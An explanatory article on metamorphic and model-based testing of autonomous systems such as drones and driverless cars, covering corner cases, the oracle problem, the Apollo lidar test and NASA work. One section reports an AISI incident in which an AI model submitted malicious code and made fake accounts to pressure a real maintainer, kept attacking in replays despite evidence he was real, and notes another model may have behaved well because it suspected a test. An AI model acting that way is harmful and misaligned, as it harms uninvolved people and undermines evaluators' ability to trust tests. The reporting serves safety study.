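# Testing autonomous systems for corner cases, and when passing the tests justifies more confidence

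## Corner cases, expected behaviour and the problem of judging a test

Autonomous systems are machines or programs, such as drones, driverless cars and warehouse robots, that choose their own actions from what they sense, without step-by-step human control. To test one, an engineer puts it in a situation, often in a simulator, lets it act, and then decides whether it acted correctly. That decision can be the hardest step. Suppose a drone takes off, flies round a wall and lands on its pad without hitting anything. The engineer may still not know whether it should have passed the wall on the left, kept two metres away from it, or hovered for four seconds before landing. Nobody specified the exact path it should take, and there probably isn't a single correct one, because many paths would have been acceptable.

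A tester can still detect some faults without knowing the correct path. If somebody moves the take-off point, the wall and the pad ten metres east and changes nothing else, the drone should fly the same path ten metres further east. If it now clips the wall, something is wrong. Lindvall, Porter and colleagues (2017) applied this kind of reasoning to drones in *Metamorphic Model-Based Testing of Autonomous Systems*. A short project description, *Automated Specification Extraction and Testing of Autonomous Systems*, says the advantage is that testers can flag unstable or unsafe flights without specifying correct behaviour for every scenario.

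### Systems, faults and failures

Song, Engström and Runeson (2021), in *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems*, reviewed 45 papers, ran a focus group and interviewed practitioners, and found no universal definition of "autonomous system". They synthesised their own: a system that performs tasks in an unstructured environment without human supervision, working out its situation, deciding, acting and adapting. Some interviewees thought that an autonomous system must change itself through learning, while others included systems that follow fixed rules. Song and colleagues include both, along with pure software such as programs that make investment decisions. For a tester, this disagreement matters less than two difficulties they describe. Designers cannot list in advance all the conditions the system will meet, and a system that keeps learning after release may respond differently to the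 same input at different times.

The system under test is whatever the tests examine, which may be the whole drone or only its obstacle detector. A fault is a defect in that system, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that a fault causes in a particular run. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A program looks up a number in a sorted list by checking the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the number, and repeating. A fault in one line makes it skip an entry whenever it moves to the upper half. With the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, a search for 25 correctly returns position 6, but searches for 18 and 40 wrongly return "not found". The fault was present in all three runs, but only two failed.

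### Two meanings of "corner case"

Engineers use the term "corner case" for situations that trouble autonomous systems, but they disagree on what it means. Some use it to mean a rare situation. BSI's *Corner case* (2020), an entry in a British Standards Institution vocabulary, applies the term to a rare but plausible combination of at least two independent values in a scenario, and uses "edge case" for a single rare value. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) reports a similar distinction, but *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) notes that authors often treat the two terms as synonyms.

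A rare combination can consist entirely of ordinary things. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman gives the example of a stop sign, a pole and a person. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the person is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the car should stay put until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Any decent set of training data contains signs, poles and people, but the car has to get right how they go together.

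Other authors use "corner case" for any situation that brings out wrong behaviour, rare or not. An early example is *DeepXplore* (2017), which introduced a method for testing neural networks. In a chapter on corner cases in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of practical methods for AI safety, Pohl, Hoffmann and colleagues describe both usages and choose this one. They define corner cases as inputs that lead to unexpected or incorrect behaviour, and add that they are not necessarily rare. Koopman prefers the term "edge case" but takes a similar view. He holds that any mistake by an autonomous vehicle, unless caused by broken equipment, means that the vehicle has met something on which it had too little training.

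Some papers try to define the term more precisely. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019) defines a corner case as a relevant object in a relevant place that a modern driving system cannot predict. An aircraft that suddenly crosses the top of the camera image is unpredictable but, for most driving purposes, irrelevant. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) define a corner case as an observation that is extremely improbable given the training data. Their criticism of lists of examples is fair, because an earlier classification counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, while the BMW and Daimler systems they mention drive themselves only in traffic jams.

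From here on, a corner case is a situation, often an unusual combination of ordinary conditions, in which a system behaves differently from how its testers expect. A plain left turn is therefore a corner case if the car gets it wrong, while a hailstorm that the car handles properly is not. A situation can stop being a corner case once somebody fixes the software. Testers can't list corner cases of this kind in advance, although they could, up to a point, list rare combinations of weather and traffic. They have to run the system, and they need some way of recognising when its behaviour departs from what they expect.

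### The oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever decides whether the outcome of a test is correct. For a payroll program, it might be a list of salaries an accountant worked out by hand. The oracle problem arises when no oracle exists or using one is impractical. Elaine Weyuker wrote about this problem in "On Testing Non-Testable Programs" (1982). Chen, Cheung and Yiu cite her for the point that in most situations testers cannot obtain an oracle in practice, although the usual testing techniques assumed they had one.

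An oracle can exist in principle but be unusable in practice. In *Metamorphic Testing*, a review of the field, Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018) consider a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. A tester could check its answer by listing every possible path and seeing whether any is shorter, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of junctions, so for a large network the list would never be finished.

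For a drone or a car, there is often no complete description of correct behaviour to compare a test result against. A person can judge a flight by watching it, but can't do this for ten thousand flights. Collisions are easy to detect automatically, and any sensible test checks for them, but a test that checks for nothing else will miss a drone that wobbled and avoided the wall only by luck.

Testers can get round this problem by comparing the system with others that do the same job. The *DeepXplore* experiments did this with neural networks. The method altered an image step by step to make three networks disagree about what it showed, and when they did, at least one of them had to be wrong. This approach needs no labelled answers, but it cannot detect a mistake that all the systems share. It also needs several comparable systems, so it does not help a drone maker with only one flight controller.

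### Comparing a system with itself

Metamorphic testing compares the system with itself. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, explain it with the sine function. A program reports that sin(12) is −0.5365. Few people could tell whether that is right without a second calculator. But mathematics guarantees that, for every x,

sin(x) = sin(π − x).

So the tester runs the program again on π − 12, about −8.858, and compares the two answers. If the second run also gives −0.5365, the relation holds. If it gives −0.5291, the gap is far too big to be rounding error, so at least one answer is wrong. The tester has found this out without knowing the true value of either.

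The run on 12 is the source test. The run on π − 12 is the follow-up test, whose input the tester makes by transforming the source test's input. The property that links the two runs is a metamorphic relation, and a pair of runs that breaks it is a violation. Chen, Kuo and colleagues define a metamorphic relation formally for a function f and a sequence of inputs x₁, …, xₙ, where n is at least 2. It is a property R that the inputs and their outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) must satisfy together. The first k inputs are source inputs, and the tester constructs the rest from them and, if necessary, from their outputs. For the sine relation, n is 2, k is 1, x₂ is π − x₁, and f(x₂) must equal f(x₁). The tester replaces f with the actual program P and checks whether the property still holds.

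The lookup program shows why outputs matter. Once the program has found 25 at position 6, the tester can look up the numbers stored at positions 5 and 7 and expect the program to return those positions. Those two lookups exposed the fault.

The property here concerns the relationship between two or more runs, unlike an ordinary check on a single run, such as the rule that a sine must lie between −1 and 1. A program can violate this property even if each of its answers looks reasonable.

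Both reviews treat a violation as proof that the program is faulty. That is correct for the sine function, because the relation is a theorem. The relation for the drone is only somebody's expectation, which may be mistaken, and the simulator may also have changed the wind between flights. For autonomous systems, it is safer to treat a violation as a possible fault that somebody has to investigate. A pass does not prove the program correct either, since a program that returned zero for every input would also satisfy the sine relation.

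### Where the method came from

Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed metamorphic testing in a 1998 technical report from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Their starting point was that testers studied the runs that revealed errors but generally took no further interest in those that passed. They recommended instead that testers assume a program is still faulty after it gives a correct-looking answer, consider which mistakes programs of that kind usually contain, and build the next test from the one that just passed.

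One of their examples is a program that solves systems of linear equations. Given three equations, it returns the right solution, which a tester can confirm by substituting it back into the equations. If the tester then swaps the second and third equations, which cannot change the answer, the program fails to find it. Its rule for choosing which equation to work with next contains an error that did not affect the first result. Even a perfect oracle for the first run would have missed this fault, because that run's output was correct.

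Segura and colleagues point out that earlier work had already checked numerical programs against identities, for instance by splitting an input x into x₁ and x₂ and testing whether P(x) = P(x₁) + P(x₂). The 1998 proposal extended this idea from identities to relations of any type. According to Chen, Kuo and colleagues, the method began as a way of generating tests, and its value against the oracle problem became clear soon afterwards. This account slightly understates the original report, which already says that the technique works without an oracle and calls this use particularly interesting.

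Metamorphic testing spread to much of the software that testers had found hardest to judge. Segura and colleagues counted 119 papers by the end of November 2015, covering more than a dozen areas of application. Chen, Kuo and colleagues report that one simple relation uncovered over 100 faults in GCC and LLVM, two widely used compilers (programs that translate source code into machine instructions). They also report new faults in three of the seven programs in the Siemens suite, a standard set that testing researchers had used for twenty years. The method was later applied to learned driving software. The survey chapter by Pohl, Hoffmann and colleagues describes DeepTest, a framework that alters camera images and checks the steering. For example, changing the contrast should not change the steering angle.

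### Generating the situations

A relation needs source tests to transform, and for an autonomous system somebody has to think up the situations, because waiting for them to occur in traffic is slow. Song and colleagues report the view that millions of kilometres of test driving could give statistical assurance about a car, but find that driving that far is too expensive and might still miss corner cases, which they describe as low-frequency errors.

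Model-based testing generates the situations automatically. *A taxonomy of model-based testing approaches*, by Utting, Pretschner and Legeard, describes it as deriving test cases from models of the system under test, its environment, or both. A model of the drone's environment might include a take-off point, between one and five obstacles, some wind and a landing pad, and specify how these can combine. Even a small model allows more combinations than anyone can run, so the tester also needs a rule for choosing among them. A tool then generates abstract tests such as "take off, wall ahead, pad behind the wall, light wind". A simulator can't run that description directly, so another piece of software, the adaptor, turns it into coordinates, a wind speed and a series of commands. Utting and colleagues advise keeping the test model reasonably independent of the developers' models, because otherwise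 an error in the design passes straight into the tests.

If the model describes how the system should behave, it can predict the outcome of each test and so serve as an oracle. A model that describes only the situations can't do this, so the tester still needs a way to judge cases like the drone that lands somewhere acceptable by a path nobody specified. Metamorphic relations provide one. The model supplies a flight, and the relation supplies a second flight and a way to compare the two, which a computer can do repeatedly without supervision.

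Some of those pairs will break the relation. The engineers investigate, repair what they can and rerun the tests, and may eventually find no violations. They need to know how to find situations in which the system does not behave as expected, and what they can conclude when they no longer find any.

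## Stating expectations as relations between runs

A computer cannot check an expectation such as "the car should be careful in fog" until the tester chooses a change to the situation (thicker fog), something to measure (the car's speed at a certain point) and a comparison (the speed must be no higher than before). The tester also has to write down what must stay the same, such as the speed limit, because a car may properly go faster in thicker fog if the limit has gone up.

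Kulshreshtha, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations*, write each relation in a three-part format taken from software requirements. "Given" introduces the starting conditions, "when" the change, and "then" how the two outcomes must compare. The fog relation might become "given an empty, straight road with a limit of 80 km/h, when fog cuts visibility from 200 metres to 80, then the car passes the same lamp post no faster than before". A program can check this relation by comparing the logs of the two runs.

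### The formal definition

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, define a metamorphic relation with sets. Let X be the set of possible inputs, Y the set of possible outputs, and f the function from X to Y that the system computes. A relation over n runs is then

R ⊂ Xⁿ × Yⁿ.

R is a set of permitted combinations of n inputs and n outputs. The tester runs the system on n related inputs and checks whether the resulting combination is in R.

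Most relations for autonomous systems involve two runs, but some need more. Liu, Luu and colleagues, in *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving*, give an example with three, for a program that finds the shortest distance d between two points in a network. Going from A to B by way of C can never be shorter than the shortest route from A to B, so

d(A, C) + d(C, B) ≥ d(A, B).

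The tester runs the program on A and B, picks any third point C, and runs it again on A and C and on C and B. If the three distances violate the triangle inequality, at least one of them is wrong.

For two runs, a more practical way to write a relation is

if C(x), then r(f(x), f(t(x))).

Here x is the source situation, t is the transformation that turns it into the follow-up situation, and r is the comparison between the two outcomes. C is the precondition x must meet for the relation to apply. The notation assumes that the same situation always produces the same outcome. A drone never flies exactly the same path twice, so in practice r has to allow some tolerance.

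### Why the property must be necessary

The relation between runs must be one that every correct system satisfies. Otherwise, a violation would not prove that the system is faulty.

A drone can behave acceptably in many ways, so a relation between its runs is a necessary condition of acceptable behaviour only if all of those ways satisfy it. Suppose a drone faces a wall nearly centred on its path and passes it on the left. The tester moves the wall five centimetres to the left, and now the drone passes on the right. Both flights are acceptable. They would violate a relation requiring the same path, but not one requiring a similar flight time.

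Weakening a relation can prevent false alarms, but it also lets more faults go undetected. For example, "The drone lands somewhere in both runs" is probably a necessary property, but very few faults would violate it. *Towards a Complete Metamorphic Testing Pipeline* (2023) therefore requires that a good relation be correct for all valid inputs and that a fault in the software be able to break it.

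The same paper points out that a violation can come from inputs to which the relation does not apply. A precondition should exclude these inputs, but testers often leave it unstated because it seems obvious. They then spend hours investigating a violation that occurred only because the relation does not hold for, say, a one-way street.

### Outcomes that should stay the same

If a tester turns an entire scene by 90 degrees, a drone should fly the same path turned by 90 degrees. With s for the scene, ρ for the rotation and f(s) for the path that the drone flies,

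f(ρ(s)) = ρ(f(s)).

The rotated path is different on the map but the same relative to the wall and the landing pad. A measurement that does not depend on compass direction, such as the flight time T, should therefore stay the same: T(f(ρ(s))) = T(f(s)). Lindvall and colleagues built their drone tests on transformations of this kind. The relation requires that everything that could affect the flight is rotated too, including the wind and the direction of the sunlight. The task must not depend on direction either, as it would if the drone had to approach the pad from the north.

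Route planning provides another example. In Zhou, Sun and colleagues, in *Metamorphic Relations for Enhancing System Understanding and Use*, the tester swaps the start a and the destination b in a network G, and the length L of the shortest path should stay the same:

L(G, a, b) = L(G, b, a).

This relation is provably true if traffic can use every link in both directions, but it is false in a city centre with one-way streets, where a correct route planner will regularly violate it.

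Whether the outcome should stay the same also depends on which outcome the tester measures. Liu and colleagues describe relations for software that steers a car from camera images. Adding rain to an image should leave the steering angle roughly as it was, because the road still bends in the same place. They count a violation when

½|δ| > θ,

where δ is the difference between the two steering outputs and θ is a threshold that the tester chooses. The relation is reasonable for steering. It would be a bad relation for speed, since a careful driver slows down in the rain.

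A program called Decictor applies the idea to whole journeys. According to *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025), it makes small changes to the surroundings that leave the best path unchanged, then looks for cases where the car abandons that path anyway. The hard part is making sure that the best path has stayed the same.

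### Outcomes that should change in a known direction

The fog relation doesn't predict the car's speed, but it does predict which way the speed may move. Let v(s) be the speed at a fixed point in scene s, and let s′ be the same scene with thicker fog. Then

v(s′) ≤ v(s).

The relation requires "no higher" rather than "lower" because a car that was already moving slowly for another reason need not slow down further. Everything else must stay the same in both runs, which can be hard to arrange. If the fog makes the car reach a junction two seconds later, it may meet a green light instead of a red one and pass the next lamp post faster. The tester can avoid this by removing the traffic lights or by measuring the speed before the junction.

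Kulshreshtha and colleagues give a relation of the same type for a simulated oil cooler on a ship's engine. If the load on the engine rises while the cooling conditions and the target oil temperature stay fixed, the oil temperature should "eventually" increase. A cooler with a controller that works well will bring the oil back to the target temperature, so the relation is false for such a cooler if "eventually" means "in the end". It is necessary only if the word means "at some moment after the load rises".

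For steering, Liu and colleagues measure leftward and rightward changes separately. Suppose the car ahead is turning left into the opposite lane. The software under test should not steer left towards it. Taking a positive δ as a change to the left, they define

M = ½|δ| if δ > 0, and M = 0 otherwise,

and count a violation when M exceeds θ. The software can steer right or carry straight on without breaking the relation.

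They also use relations in which the steering should change by at least a certain amount, in either direction. In some of these, taken from earlier studies, the tester inserts a car close in front and expects the software to steer to reduce the risk of a collision. Correct software probably doesn't have to satisfy this relation, because a good driver who finds a car close in front may well brake and stay in lane, and the three programs they tested control only the steering.

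They wrote 75 new relations, applied them to images from a set of 5,615 road photographs, and measured how well each relation detects failures by the share of tests that violated it. For relations involving an object moving forward, that share reached 73.1% on one program and 90.8% on another. Such figures could mean that the programs are poor or that the relations demand something good driving does not require, and the share alone does not show which. The share also depends on the threshold θ. On the third program, the average fell from 37.8% to 0.4% as θ rose from 0.01 to 0.2.

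### An AI agent that should have changed course

Some expectations of this type concern decisions rather than speeds or angles. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was running cybersecurity exercises with AI models when one of them, Mythos 5, attacked a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise (AISI, 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*). It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character.

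In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI then replayed the scenario with simulated tools, so that nothing could reach the real internet. They started from the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during long tasks, removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated, and then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the internet was real. They ran 25 trials at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16.

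If a(k) is the share of trials in which the model continues the attack after k additions, one would expect a(16) < a(0), meaning that attacks become rarer. But the share did not fall, and the model continued the attack in all 25 trials with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

A relation like this requires the model to take in the new information. To check this, the researchers asked the model separately about the maintainer. After about four additions, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, so it had taken in the information, at least when answering questions. The relation also requires that the model not behave well merely because it suspects a test. A newer model, Opus 5.5, did not attack in the replay, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be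 partly because it was more aware that its conduct might be under test. The experiment has the same structure as metamorphic testing, with a source scenario, an altered copy, and an expectation about how behaviour should differ between them, although AISI did not use that term.

### Outcomes that should contain other outcomes

Sometimes a tester cannot say that two outcomes should be equal, but can say that one should include everything in the other. Zhou and colleagues describe relations of this kind for search engines. If every page that satisfies query X₂ must also satisfy query X₁, then

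Pages(X₂) ⊆ Pages(X₁).

A search for "drones and batteries" should not find a page that a search for "drones" misses. This expectation applies only if the collection of pages stays the same between the two searches and the engine returns every matching page, not just the best few hundred.

For a car, the outcome can be the set of obstacles that its software detects. Let O be that set for one scene, and O′ the set after the tester has added something harmless. No obstacle should disappear, so

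O ⊆ O′.

This relation applies only if the added object does not hide anything. A van parked on the pavement may be harmless to the car but still block the car's view of a child.

### The Baidu Apollo test

In March 2018, Zhou and Sun reported that they had used this relation to find a fault in Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. They tested the part that detects obstacles with lidar, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and records their reflections as a cloud of points. Apollo first uses a map to discard points outside the drivable area. A neural network then groups the remaining points into obstacles, and a further step draws a box round each one.

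The relation came from Baidu's specification of the filter. If the software discards points outside the drivable area, a few extra points there from dust, an insect or sensor noise must not make an obstacle on the road disappear. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) summarises the relation as requiring that such noise not affect the detection of obstacles inside the area. This requirement is slightly stronger than O ⊆ O′, which allows new obstacles to appear as long as none vanish.

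For each of three noise levels, Zhou and Sun drew 1,000 frames at random from recordings that Baidu had published. A frame is the cloud of points at one moment. They ran the software on each frame, added points at random outside the drivable area, and ran it again, for a total of 3,000 pairs of runs. The original points all stayed in place, so the added points could not hide anything.

| Points added | Pairs | Violations | Share |
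|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 27 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 121 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 335 | 33.5% |

A frame normally contained more than 100,000 points, so ten extra points increased the total by less than 0.01%. In one pair, adding ten points made a pedestrian on the road disappear from the results.

Zhou and Sun compared only the number of obstacles in the two runs, and counted a violation when |O| > |O′|. This was more convenient than checking whether O ⊆ O′, which requires a program to work out which obstacle in the second run corresponds to which in the first. If O ⊆ O′ holds, the second number cannot be smaller, so every violation they counted is also a violation of the full relation. But some violations of the full relation go uncounted. Suppose the software finds a pedestrian and a car in the first run, and the same car plus a phantom obstacle in the second. Both runs contain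 two obstacles, so the pair passes even though the software missed the pedestrian in the second run. The true violation rates may therefore have been higher than those in the table.

Even the full relation would have missed some faults, because an obstacle that the software overlooks in both runs does not violate it. The percentages refer to single frames, and Zhou and Sun left out the component that follows obstacles from frame to frame, which might keep track of one that is missed for a moment. A rate of 2.7% therefore does not mean that a car would fail to notice 2.7% of pedestrians.

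The Apollo team confirmed the error on 19 March and suggested further training with altered data. Liu and colleagues, like others who cite the test, mention that Zhou and Sun had reported the error eight days before an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. Zhou and Sun had no access to Uber's software, so their result cannot explain that accident.

### Where relations come from

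The Apollo relation shows that a specification can be useful even when it is far from complete. Baidu's description of one filter stated what the software should ignore, though it did not define correct driving or even correct obstacle detection. Any such statement gives a relation that testers can check by changing the thing that should not matter and seeing whether the outcome changes.

Traffic rules are another source of these relations. If drivers must give way to people on a crossing, a tester can add a pedestrian stepping onto it and require the car to enter the crossing no earlier than it did in the original run. Kulshreshtha and colleagues describe an existing tool that derives relations from driving rules, builds follow-up tests from existing ones, runs them and reports violations.

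Early users of metamorphic testing worked out relations from scratch for each program. Zhou and colleagues instead propose reusable patterns. The most general is symmetry, in which the tester finds two views of a situation that should be equivalent and compares what the system does with each. They also propose a "change direction" pattern for constructing the follow-up input, which could be applied by reversing a route. Using such relations, they found previously unknown failures in products including Google Maps and face recognition software.

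Symmetry can, however, suggest relations that a correct system need not satisfy. A tester might expect a car to drive a mirror image of its original path when the whole scene is mirrored. That is sensible in an empty car park, but on a public road mirroring puts the traffic on the wrong side and makes the signs unreadable. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a student asks Google for American inventors in English and then in Chinese, expecting similar lists. Thomas Edison comes first in the Chinese list but is not in the top five in the English one. That is odd, but a search engine need not give the same list in both languages. Zhou and colleagues present the comparison as a way for users to learn how a system behaves, which is a good use for an expectation that may not be a necessary property.

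Testers therefore usually need a domain expert who knows the exceptions. According to Zhou and colleagues, a few hours of training are often enough for people to start choosing relations and inputs. But it takes experience with roads to know that a mirrored road scene breaks the traffic rules, and experience with engines to know that a good controller will bring the oil back to its target temperature.

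### Relations written by language models

Finding relations by hand is slow, and researchers increasingly use large language models to do it. Zheng and colleagues reviewed 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with such models. In some of these studies, the models derive relations from requirements, documentation or source code. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) uses such models to add relations to fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of random inputs. Without relations to check, simple fuzzing detects little besides crashes.

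Kulshreshtha and colleagues describe three earlier studies of how good the generated relations are. In one, domain experts checked relations that ChatGPT proposed for nine software systems. Some were new and useful, but the researchers concluded that a person still had to validate them. In another, on driving systems, ChatGPT produced varied relations, which covered more of the system's behaviour when the researchers fed earlier results back to ChatGPT. The third turned requirements written in ordinary language into relations that a computer could run. Language models have improved considerably since ChatGPT appeared, so these studies probably understate what current ones can do.

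Their own system divides the work between several agents. One extracts requirements from the specification, and another proposes relations in the given-when-then form. A third, using a stronger model, checks whether each proposal is factually correct, causally plausible and testable. Ordinary software then runs the tests. They report that the system produced meaningful relations and tests for the oil cooler, but they call the results preliminary and say that getting the same output each time remains difficult.

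The oil cooler relation came from this system, and it suggests that reviewers should look for missing preconditions. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about engines, so it is unlikely to produce a relation in which oil cools when the load rises. It is more likely to produce one that holds for most engines most of the time but lacks a precondition. Such a relation sounds plausible and passes most of its tests, so its fault may only become apparent when a correct system violates it.

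### Choosing a varied set

A single relation detects only some kinds of fault, so testers use several. In 2014, Liu and others reported that a small number of diverse relations could detect faults almost as well as a test oracle. This comparison can be made only on programs that have an oracle, so the result may not carry over to a driverless car.

Diversity among the relations matters. *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing* (2021) notes that relations differ greatly in how well they detect faults, and that some tend to detect the same ones. Suppose a program has 100 possible faults and each of two relations can detect 60 of them. If they detect the same 60, the second relation detects no additional faults. If the second detects 60% of the 40 faults that the first misses, the two together detect 60 + 24 = 84.

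For the drone, turning the scene by 90 degrees and by 180 degrees is likely to expose much the same faults, such as an error in handling compass directions. A relation about wind or obstacle size would probably add more than a third rotation. Rotations won't expose a drone that always flies 20 centimetres from the wall, because it will do so in every direction. To catch that fault, the tester needs a relation about something else, or an ordinary check on each flight that the drone stays far enough from the wall.

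## Modelling scenarios and generating tests, with the drone study of 2017

The rule that a drone's flight should turn with the scene applies to any scene, so a tester using it still has to come up with many scenes. In model-based testing, the tester describes once what happens in a flight and what can vary between flights, and a tool generates flights from that description.

### Describing a flight as a state machine

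Many such models are state machines. A state machine lists the states a system can be in and the transitions that lead from one state to another. For an invented drone that has to take off, get past any obstacles and land on a pad, eight transitions are enough:

| From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| On the ground | Taking off | the drone receives the start command |
| Taking off | Approaching | it reaches cruising height and the way is clear |
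| Taking off | Avoiding | it reaches cruising height with an obstacle in range |
| Approaching | Avoiding | an obstacle comes into range |
| Avoiding | Approaching | the way is clear again |
| Approaching | Landing | it is above the pad |
| Avoiding | Landing | it is above the pad with an obstacle still in range |
| Landing | On the ground | it touches down |

*Automated System-level Testing of Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Sartaj, Muqeet and colleagues, 2024) uses a larger state machine to model ArduCopter, a widely used open-source autopilot. The drone starts idle, arms its motors and takes off. It can then climb, descend, circle, hold its position, hold its altitude or land. The states for climbing and descending each contain a smaller machine for flying straight, turning left and turning right. The model has to start and end on the ground, because a tool can't make a drone circle until it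 has got the drone into the air.

Sartaj and colleagues also attach limits to the states, such as a maximum height during take-off and a maximum speed during landing. A program can check these limits on a single flight. But a drone could stay within all of them and still take a worse route whenever the scene faces north, and a tester would have to compare flights to notice.

Checking that the states come in a permitted order is not enough either. Adigun, Eisele and Felderer (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations*, flew drones in the Gazebo simulator and saw one avoid an obstacle, suddenly register that it had reached its waypoints, and land, although it was nowhere near them. The model in the table above permits the transition from avoiding to landing. Only the condition in the third column rules it out here, so the test has to check that condition against the drone's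 true position in the simulator. A developer of the control software suspected that the instruction to head for the waypoint conflicted with the instruction to move away from the obstacle. After a change that suspended the first instruction during avoidance, Adigun and colleagues could no longer reproduce the fault.

### Marking what may vary

The state machine fixes the order of events but not the wall's width or position, so the tester lists these parameters and gives each a range. Murschitz, Zendel and colleagues, in *An Experience Report on Requirements-Driven Model-Based Synthetic Vision Testing*, did this for software that spots other aircraft in a drone's video stream. They took the ranges from real-world observations and the task's requirements. If the ranges are too narrow, the suite misses situations that the drone will meet, but if they are too wide, engineers spend their time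 on failures in situations that it never will.

Drawing values at random from the ranges tends to produce many similar scenes. Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, wanted more variety in their tests of PX4-Avoidance, an obstacle-avoidance system for drones. Each test places two box-shaped obstacles in an area of 70 by 40 metres, and five numbers describe the size, position and rotation of each box. Their generator first picks a combination of categories, such as how far the boxes intrude into the flight path, how wide a passage they leave, and in which of eight directions the second box lies from the first. It then draws numbers that fit. Even so, only 265 of the 2,716 flights they generated in this way for one straight mission, about one in ten, brought the drone within 1.5 metres of an obstacle.

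For metamorphic testing, the tester also has to decide at which stage each parameter may vary. The formation of the obstacles can differ between source tests, but must stay the same between a source test and its follow-up. The follow-up changes the direction the whole scene faces. For everything else that could affect the flight, such as the wind, the sunlight and the battery charge, the tester has to decide whether to turn it with the scene or hold it constant because direction doesn't matter to it, and it is easy to forget one of these factors.

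### Choosing paths through the model

A test is a path through the state machine from take-off to touchdown. The invented drone can alternate between approaching and avoiding any number of times, so there is no limit to the number of paths, and the tester needs a rule for when to stop adding tests. Sartaj and colleagues mention three common rules, which require the tests to cover every state, every transition, or every pair of consecutive transitions.

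One flight covers every state of the invented drone: take off, approach, avoid, approach, land. It misses two of the eight transitions. A second flight covers those by placing an obstacle beside the take-off point and the pad just behind the obstacle, so the drone goes from taking off to avoiding to landing. Covering all 12 pairs of consecutive transitions within a flight takes two more flights, four in total. One of the extra flights has no obstacles. In the other, the drone has to avoid an obstacle as soon as it takes off, then approaches the pad, avoids a second obstacle and lands with that obstacle still in range.

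In *Model-based testing of NASA systems*, Ganesan, Lindvall and colleagues report finding a fault in a NASA messaging framework that shows why tests should cover pairs of transitions. A program that connected to the framework, disconnected and connected again sometimes failed. A test that connects and disconnects once covers both transitions and passes. The fault lies in connecting again after disconnecting, and a suite is guaranteed to include that sequence only if it must cover pairs. In another sequence, a program subscribed to a topic, published one message on it and asked for the next message twice, and sometimes received one message too many. These tests are easy to write but hard to think of, and Ganesan and colleagues list missed corner cases among the problems with hand-written tests at NASA.

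Pair coverage would not have been enough to reveal another fault they found. One component of NASA's flight software failed to release file descriptors, the numbers a program uses to refer to its open files, when it removed a file system. Every short sequence worked, and programs ran out of descriptors only after fairly long tests. Likewise, a drone whose position estimate drifts slightly with each manoeuvre would pass all four flights above but miss the pad after the twentieth obstacle.

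Few people want to draw a state machine of realistic size by hand. Ganesan and colleagues wrote short programs describing the behaviour they expected, and a tool called Spec Explorer generated the state machines from them. This requires some programming skill and a specification to start from, although they found that writing the model also exposed mistakes in the specification.

### From a path to a pair of flights

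The adaptor turns the path into commands and coordinates that a simulator can run. Keeping it separate from the model can save a lot of work. When NASA's messaging framework gained a C# version, Ganesan's group generated a large test suite for it in one day, because only the translation of the steps had to change.

To make the follow-up flight, a program moves every point p of the scene to

p′ = R(θ)p + d,

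where R(θ) turns the scene by the angle θ and d shifts it. Suppose the drone takes off at (0, 0), with a wall 10 metres to the east and the pad 20 metres to the east. A quarter turn anticlockwise and a shift of 100 metres east and 50 north put the take-off point at (100, 50), the wall at (100, 60) and the pad at (100, 70). The program must also turn the wall itself, the direction in which the drone initially faces, and the wind. The shift leaves these directions alone.

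After both flights, the comparison program reverses the transformation for every point on the follow-up path,

p = R(−θ)(p′ − d),

which lays the second path over the first. The program then compares the gap between the two curves with a tolerance.

Some transformations are easy to apply but don't keep the flight the same. Adigun and colleagues had a drone fly from A to B past some obstacles and then back. They first planned to require the same number of avoidance manoeuvres in both directions, but they realised that their avoidance algorithm could properly take a different path on the way back, so they required at least one manoeuvre each way instead. The drone satisfied this weaker relation even though it was zigzagging around the obstacles. They found the zigzag from the manoeuvre counts, distances and times. The drone typically needed about 12 manoeuvres on the way out and 6 on the way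 back, and in one run it flew 190 metres in 252 seconds going out and 127 metres in 76 seconds coming back. They traced the zigzag to the fixed distance at which avoidance switched on.

### Equivalent queries at NASA

Lindvall's group at the Fraunhofer Center for Experimental Software Engineering in Maryland worked out this combination of models and relations on a database before applying it to drones. NASA's Data Access Toolkit lets analysts query a large store of telemetry, the readings that remote equipment sends back. Lindvall, Ganesan and colleagues (2015) explain in *Metamorphic model-based testing applied on NASA DAT* that users don't know the data well and the toolkit may transform it in several ways before they see it, so nobody could tell whether the answer to a full-scale query was right. Other teams had already tested individual functions and tried small cases by hand.

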